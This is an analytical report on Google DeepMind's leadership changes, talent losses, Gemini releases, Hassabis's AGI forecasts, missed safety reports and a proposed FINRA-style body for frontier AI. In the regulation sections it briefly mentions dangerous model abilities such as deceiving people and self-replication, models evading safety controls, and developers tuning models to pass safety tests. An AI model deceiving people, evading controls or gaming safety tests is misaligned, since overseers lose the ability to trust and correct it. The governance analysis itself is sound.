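Shazeer had left Google once before. He helped build LaMDA in 2021 and quit in frustration because Google was slow to turn it into a product. People in the industry believe he wrote a leaked anonymous memo that called the company too bureaucratic and risk-averse. In 2024 Google brought him back through a licensing deal with his start-up, Character.ai, for a reported $2.7 billion. Kahn thought the old criticisms still applied, and current and former staff told him much the same.

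Kahn also reported the view of Alphabet's defenders, who said that a company with billions of users and profits to protect for its shareholders could not take the same risks as OpenAI or Anthropic. He suggested that Google might not need to win, because its enormous reach would probably be enough if it roughly matched its rivals' technology. But he added that aiming only to avoid losing was unlikely to attract or keep the best researchers.

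Kahn's guess that Jumper had seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic has some support. Jumper was interested in using language models as scientific tools, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said the company would do more in biology. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper there. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so money could also explain these moves, although Kahn thought that motive unlikely.

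### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took charge of the lab and Gemini's development. According to Nolan, Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab.

On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. Vinyals was among those who went with him. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026), the two had been Gemini's remaining co-leads. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

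In June, Kahn had written that Hassabis would no doubt be doing all he could to put the lab back in the lead. This now looks mistaken, at least about his role in Gemini. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Semafor that he had been handing responsibility for Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for about a year, and that nobody had forced him out. Their account appeared on the day of the announcement in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). People close to an executive have reason to describe an exit as voluntary, but one of the engineers who spoke to Nolan also said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time.

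Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google denied the shift and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research freedom, with Hassabis and much of the leadership staying in London. The reporting line to Pichai supports the engineers' view that the lab has moved closer to the rest of Google, whatever happens to its London office.

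This record does not include Kahn's view of the change. The early August stories on Fortune's DeepMind page include Nolan's report but nothing by Kahn on the subject.

### Did Google cut back on science?

The lab kept doing science after the merger. Kahn reported on its software for solving geometry problems in January 2024 (listed on Fortune's DeepMind page) and on another mathematics result that July (listed among his Fortune articles). AlphaFold 3 came out between those two reports. The 2024 Nobel Prize is weaker evidence, because it honoured work the lab had done before the merger.

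Kahn's warning, however, was about science with no direct bearing on Google's business, and some of this work is commercially relevant. Isomorphic Labs helped develop AlphaFold 3 and hopes to make money from drug design. Better mathematical reasoning is useful in a general-purpose model such as Gemini. Nuclear fusion is a better counterexample, and the lab was still assigning people to it in 2026.

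By June 2026 Kahn had noticed "a sense that science is now less of a priority" than in the years just before ChatGPT. He did not say who had this sense. In the same passage he noted that the lab still had a large science team and had recently built a Gemini-powered system to help researchers in many fields.

That August, Nolan found stronger evidence. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees said that the lab had organised itself more tightly around Gemini. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were then asked to build products. Nolan also cited a Financial Times report that the lab had reassigned most of the AlphaFold 2 paper's authors within a year. Some moved to Gemini, but others went to enzyme design, genomics, fusion or Isomorphic.

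Her article also presents figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers and engineers through public information:

| Measure | Zeki's finding |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 49% in 2022–23, 18.6% in 2025–26 |
| People hired for each one who left DeepMind | about 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 |
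| Authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper who have left | 13 of 29 |
| Language and multimodal specialists in the past year | 19.2% of leavers, 15.6% of joiners |

These numbers show that DeepMind has lost much of its advantage in hiring, but not that it is shrinking. Zeki described the last row as a net loss of specialists. But with two people joining for every one who left, 100 leavers would include about 19 specialists and 200 joiners about 31, so the lab would have gained specialists even as their share of its staff fell. The AlphaFold figure covers the whole period since the paper appeared in 2021, and Nolan gave no comparable figure for other teams.

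Zeki also found that DeepMind was gaining ground in machine learning for science, which counts against the view that Google has abandoned the field. The lab's tighter publishing rules, including a six-month delay for some papers, are more relevant to Kahn's idea of science as a gift. But the reported delay applies to strategically sensitive work on generative AI, so it is not evidence that the lab is holding back its biology research.

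Kahn's first warning was therefore partly right. Gemini has taken priority and drawn some people away from science, but a substantial science programme has survived. Figures for the money and computing power each receives would be better evidence than staff departures. The August change could favour either science or Gemini, because Hassabis now has more time for science, including the commercial work at Isomorphic, but the person running the lab is also responsible for Gemini.

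### Gemini 4 and the leading group

In his June newsletter, Kahn also asked whether Google DeepMind was dropping out of the leading group of AI labs. He had good reason to ask at the time, because Google had gone about four months without widely releasing a new frontier model, while Anthropic had made two significant updates to its Claude Opus models and introduced a more powerful class called Mythos.

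Google's position worsened over the summer. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but had not released it by 10 August. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest available model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

Nolan's sources also offered a more specific explanation than Kahn's complaint about bureaucracy. Three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One said that in summer 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals were improving at programming and long tasks. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in both areas. The engineers were describing a wrong choice of priorities, which a fast-moving company can also make, though a slow culture may have made the mistake harder to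 correct.

Kavukcuoglu said in September that the next flagship model was close, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Gemini 4 followed in October, and Fortune covered it in a newsletter titled *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026). The title suggests that Google had rejoined the leading AI developers little more than three months after Kahn asked his question, although a headline is weaker evidence than an independent ranking.

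Hill-Smith told Nolan in August that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on having the best model, but that Google could do very well without leading because it also has its own chips, cloud business and applications. Kahn made a similar argument about Google's reach in June.

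## Hassabis on AGI and its risks, and Google's safety disclosures

Most of Hassabis's AGI forecasts in Fortune appear in articles by Kahn's colleagues. Kahn has written more about what Hassabis wants companies and governments to do about the risks, and about whether Google has kept its promises.

### When AGI might arrive

Kahn's most detailed report of a forecast is *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), published on 23 January 2026. It draws on public appearances at the World Economic Forum, not on an interview. Hassabis said that AI systems at the time were "nowhere near" AGI and put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. He thought "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" first. He found those systems lacking in learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning.

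Hassabis used "AGI" to mean a system with every human cognitive ability, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. It would have to come up with important conjectures of its own, which he considered much harder than proving existing ones.

This put Hassabis between two other speakers. Amodei expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thought large language models would never reach human-level intelligence. Kahn's opening places Hassabis too close to LeCun by saying that both men asserted that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. The Hassabis remarks that Kahn later quotes are milder, and leave open the possibility of getting there by adding a breakthrough or two to today's models.

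Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reported another forecast from a Wall Street Journal conference. Fortune's DeepMind page lists two 2025 stories by Burleigh with forecasts in their headlines. The July 2026 forecast is from Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Axios quoted the last forecast from his memo to staff on 5 August, the day Nolan reported that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive.

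| Date | Forecast | Years implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | by about 2033 | Bove |
| March 2025 | just over five years | about 2030 | Burleigh |
| June 2025 | five years | about 2030 | Burleigh |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Kahn |
| July 2026 | "probably only a few short years away" | none given | Hassabis |
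| August 2026 | "close at hand" | none given | Axios |

Hassabis's views changed less between January and August than his much more confident tone suggests. In January, "nowhere near" described what the systems could do, while in August "close at hand" described when AGI would arrive. His definition of AGI was almost the same in July as in January, so he had not made it easier to meet. He does seem to expect AGI sooner than he did in January, although "a few short years" could still mean five. Over the longer period his expected date has hardly moved, since every row of the table is compatible with a date in the early 2030s.

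### Benefits and dangers

In the July essay, Hassabis predicted that AGI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, through new drugs, clean energy and new materials. He had made a similar case on a Fortune podcast, using the phrase "radical abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reported that Hassabis predicted a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years. It is too early to test these forecasts, but Isomorphic's delayed drug trials are a reason to be cautious about his dates.

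Hassabis has also become more specific about the dangers. In May 2026 he said the public was "right to be concerned" and mentioned engineered pathogens and cyberattacks, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). In the essay he wrote that frontier models already posed problems for cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow, and that people would need ways to control self-improving systems. He gave a shorter timescale in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, saying that open-source models beyond any government's control could have such capabilities within 18 months.

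The words "extremely bad" in the headline of Kahn's newsletter of 26 May 2023 come from a 2022 survey of AI researchers, not from Hassabis. Kahn (2023) reported in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* that about half of them saw a greater than 10% chance that AI's impact would be "extremely bad", possibly including human extinction. A quarter put the chance at zero. Kahn was not sure who was right, but thought any real chance of extinction justified having some smart people work on preventing it.

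Hassabis's best-known call for caution, his remark against moving fast and breaking things, predates the race with ChatGPT. TIME first published it in January 2023 in a profile by Billy Perrigo, but *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) dates the interview to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Hassabis was therefore not making excuses for Google's slow response to a rival. *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (Public Policy Forum, 2023) describes him repeating the point in Toronto in October 2023, about six weeks before Gemini launched.

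Perrigo's profile also has evidence that DeepMind was already making compromises. In 2022 DeepMind published Chinchilla, research on getting more capable models from the same computing power. Its ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would help less scrupulous companies, and DeepMind went ahead partly because others already knew about the effect. But it was holding back its chatbot Sparrow to add features such as citing sources.

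By 2026 Hassabis was willing to say that slower progress "may be a good thing", as Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. That April he told a London audience that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered more than the commercial race, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Forget the chatbot wars*.

### What Google DeepMind's researchers recommended

Kahn's May 2023 newsletter was mainly about a paper on testing AI for extreme risks. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind led the work, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits. They listed nine dangerous abilities that developers should test for, including conducting cyberattacks, deceiving people, gaining access to weapons and self-replication.

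The researchers wanted outside experts to test powerful models before release. Regulators, other labs and the wider scientific community would see the results. After release, developers would keep monitoring their models and report worrying incidents, much as drug companies report side effects.

Kahn valued the paper mostly as a sign that rival labs could still cooperate. He did not know how long that cooperation would last without a government-sponsored process. He also suggested that it might be most sensible to stop building more powerful systems until people understood how to control them.

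### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Less than two years later, Google released a frontier model without publishing a safety report. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March 2025. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release with three sets of promises:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety tests, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
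- Under a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, it had agreed to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of advanced systems.
- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised openness about its risk assessments, including how governments and other outsiders took part in them.

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether the British or US government's AI safety institute had tested the model. A model card appeared about three weeks after the launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes the card as only six pages long.

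Google denied breaking its commitments. It called the model a "preview" and said a more detailed technical report would follow with the final version. It said it would publish such a report "once per model family".

The dispute therefore depends on what counts as a release. The passages Nolan and Kahn quoted set no deadline, but they also make no exception for previews. Google was already making the model widely available to US college students, and calling it a preview did not reduce the risk.

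Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" because it lacked important test results. For example, it gave no details of attempts to trick the model into providing instructions for a bioweapon. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its tests, or might be withholding results until it released the model to all users. He also worried about having one report per model family, because a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

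In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". The activist group PauseAI published the letter, and Nolan (2025) reported on it in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google had published a longer report in late June, about three months after the public first got access to the model.

Google, which had avoided the question in April, replied that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It did not say whether the institute had finished its tests before the launch. The lawmakers asked Google to name its outside testers, give the dates of their work, and count a model as deployed once the public could use it. That definition would prevent Google from arguing that a model in preview had not been deployed.

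The evidence on other Gemini models is limited. AIChief's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro AI report lacks key safety insights* reported that Google had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. This is weaker evidence that Google broke its promise, because the White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. All these stories predate Gemini 3, so they don't show whether Google has published its reports on time since then.

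### Did competition override caution?

In April 2023 Kahn warned that Google's commercial reasons to hurry might override Hassabis's caution. The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode partly supports him, because Google released its most capable model to the public before outsiders could read about its risks, although researchers at its own lab had recommended sharing test results before release.

Competition is a plausible reason for Google's lapses. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure to be first than they used to be. Google's rivals had similar lapses. OpenAI published its report on a model called Deep Research weeks after the launch, and Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's. But the Trump administration had also signalled lighter regulation of AI, which may have made all these companies less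 worried about breaking promises.

One late report cannot prove that Google skipped any tests, that the model was dangerous or that anyone overruled Hassabis. Evidence that Google had become less cautious would have to come from inside the lab, such as the dates of its safety tests or an account from someone who saw them cut short.

Google's conduct in 2026 doesn't settle the question. In his 21 July newsletter, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Kahn reported that Google would initially release a Gemini model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities only to governments and trusted partners, which looks like caution. Google had also delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, but reportedly because of its coding performance rather than safety.

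### The plan for a FINRA for AI

Most of that newsletter is about the essay Hassabis had published a week earlier, on 14 July. In it, he proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerages. The brokerages fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it.

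AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's funding. The body would need enough money to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale computing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. It would test these models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety controls. It would update the tests regularly and eventually write some that the labs could not see in advance. Otherwise, developers could tune their models to do well on the tests without making them safer.

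At first, labs would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the risks became serious enough.

Kahn wrote that labs would submit models "at least 30 days" before release, but Hassabis's wording made 30 days the maximum. Under that wording, a lab could submit a model two days before launch and still comply.

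The idea predated Hassabis's essay. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, noted that he had proposed a similar body in April and that Google had published its own version in June. Hassabis's essay was personal, but it closely matched Google's policy, a connection Kahn does not mention.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly supported the plan, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed polite interest. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, under which the SEC would oversee the new body.

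### Objections and replies

Kahn gave the most space to conflicts of interest. A regulator that depends on companies for money may be too lenient with them, and FINRA's critics say this has happened. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said its fines were so low that some larger brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, thought at least 13 brokerages deserved it.

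Hassabis's answer is a board with an independent majority. But according to Thomas, FINRA already has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so a majority is not enough to prevent such complaints. Thomas suggested further protections, including a government supervisor that could impose its own rules if the body failed to act. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) wanted to keep industry money out of setting safety standards altogether. They compared industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which companies paid the agencies that rated them.

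Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, objected to making the system voluntary at first. He understood the practical case for it, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis had written that formal requirements "could quickly follow" once the tests worked, but he gave no date and did not say who would decide. Thomas thought fully implementing such a system would require legislation, which the labs and the White House cannot pass by themselves.

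The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode strengthens Bengio's case. Hassabis wanted to encourage practices such as publishing model cards, which Google had already promised to do in 2023.

Kahn also pointed out that the scheme would not cover some models. A US requirement would apply to foreign companies that wanted American users, and other countries might rely on the body's decisions, as many do with US drug approvals. But a government building a model for its own military would not need access to the US market, and its model could still endanger people everywhere. Hassabis hoped the US body would lead to shared international standards, but governments would still have to agree to apply those standards to their own secret systems.

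Despite these problems, Kahn concluded that the plan "might be the closest thing we are going to get" under the Trump administration, which had repeatedly rejected a licensing system for AI. Hassabis's plan kept the regulator at some distance from the government, began with voluntary tests and did not need taxpayers' money. These are good reasons to think Trump might accept it, but not that it would work. Amodei had called for a stronger alternative, a federal agency much like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

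### The White House accord

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the new body operating before the end of 2026, but by early December there was no public sign of it. On 29 September, Trump and six companies had instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

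The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* named them as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. By 31 December, each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Missing the date carries no penalties, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

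Outside auditors would meet part of Bengio's demand, but this arrangement is weaker than the one Hassabis proposed. Each company will hire its own auditor, which is closer to the old credit-rating system than a shared testing body would be. The auditors will also start work before the rules are ready, because the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Kahn expected little from the administration in July, and so far it has delivered even less than the plan he thought it might accept. That could change, since the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.
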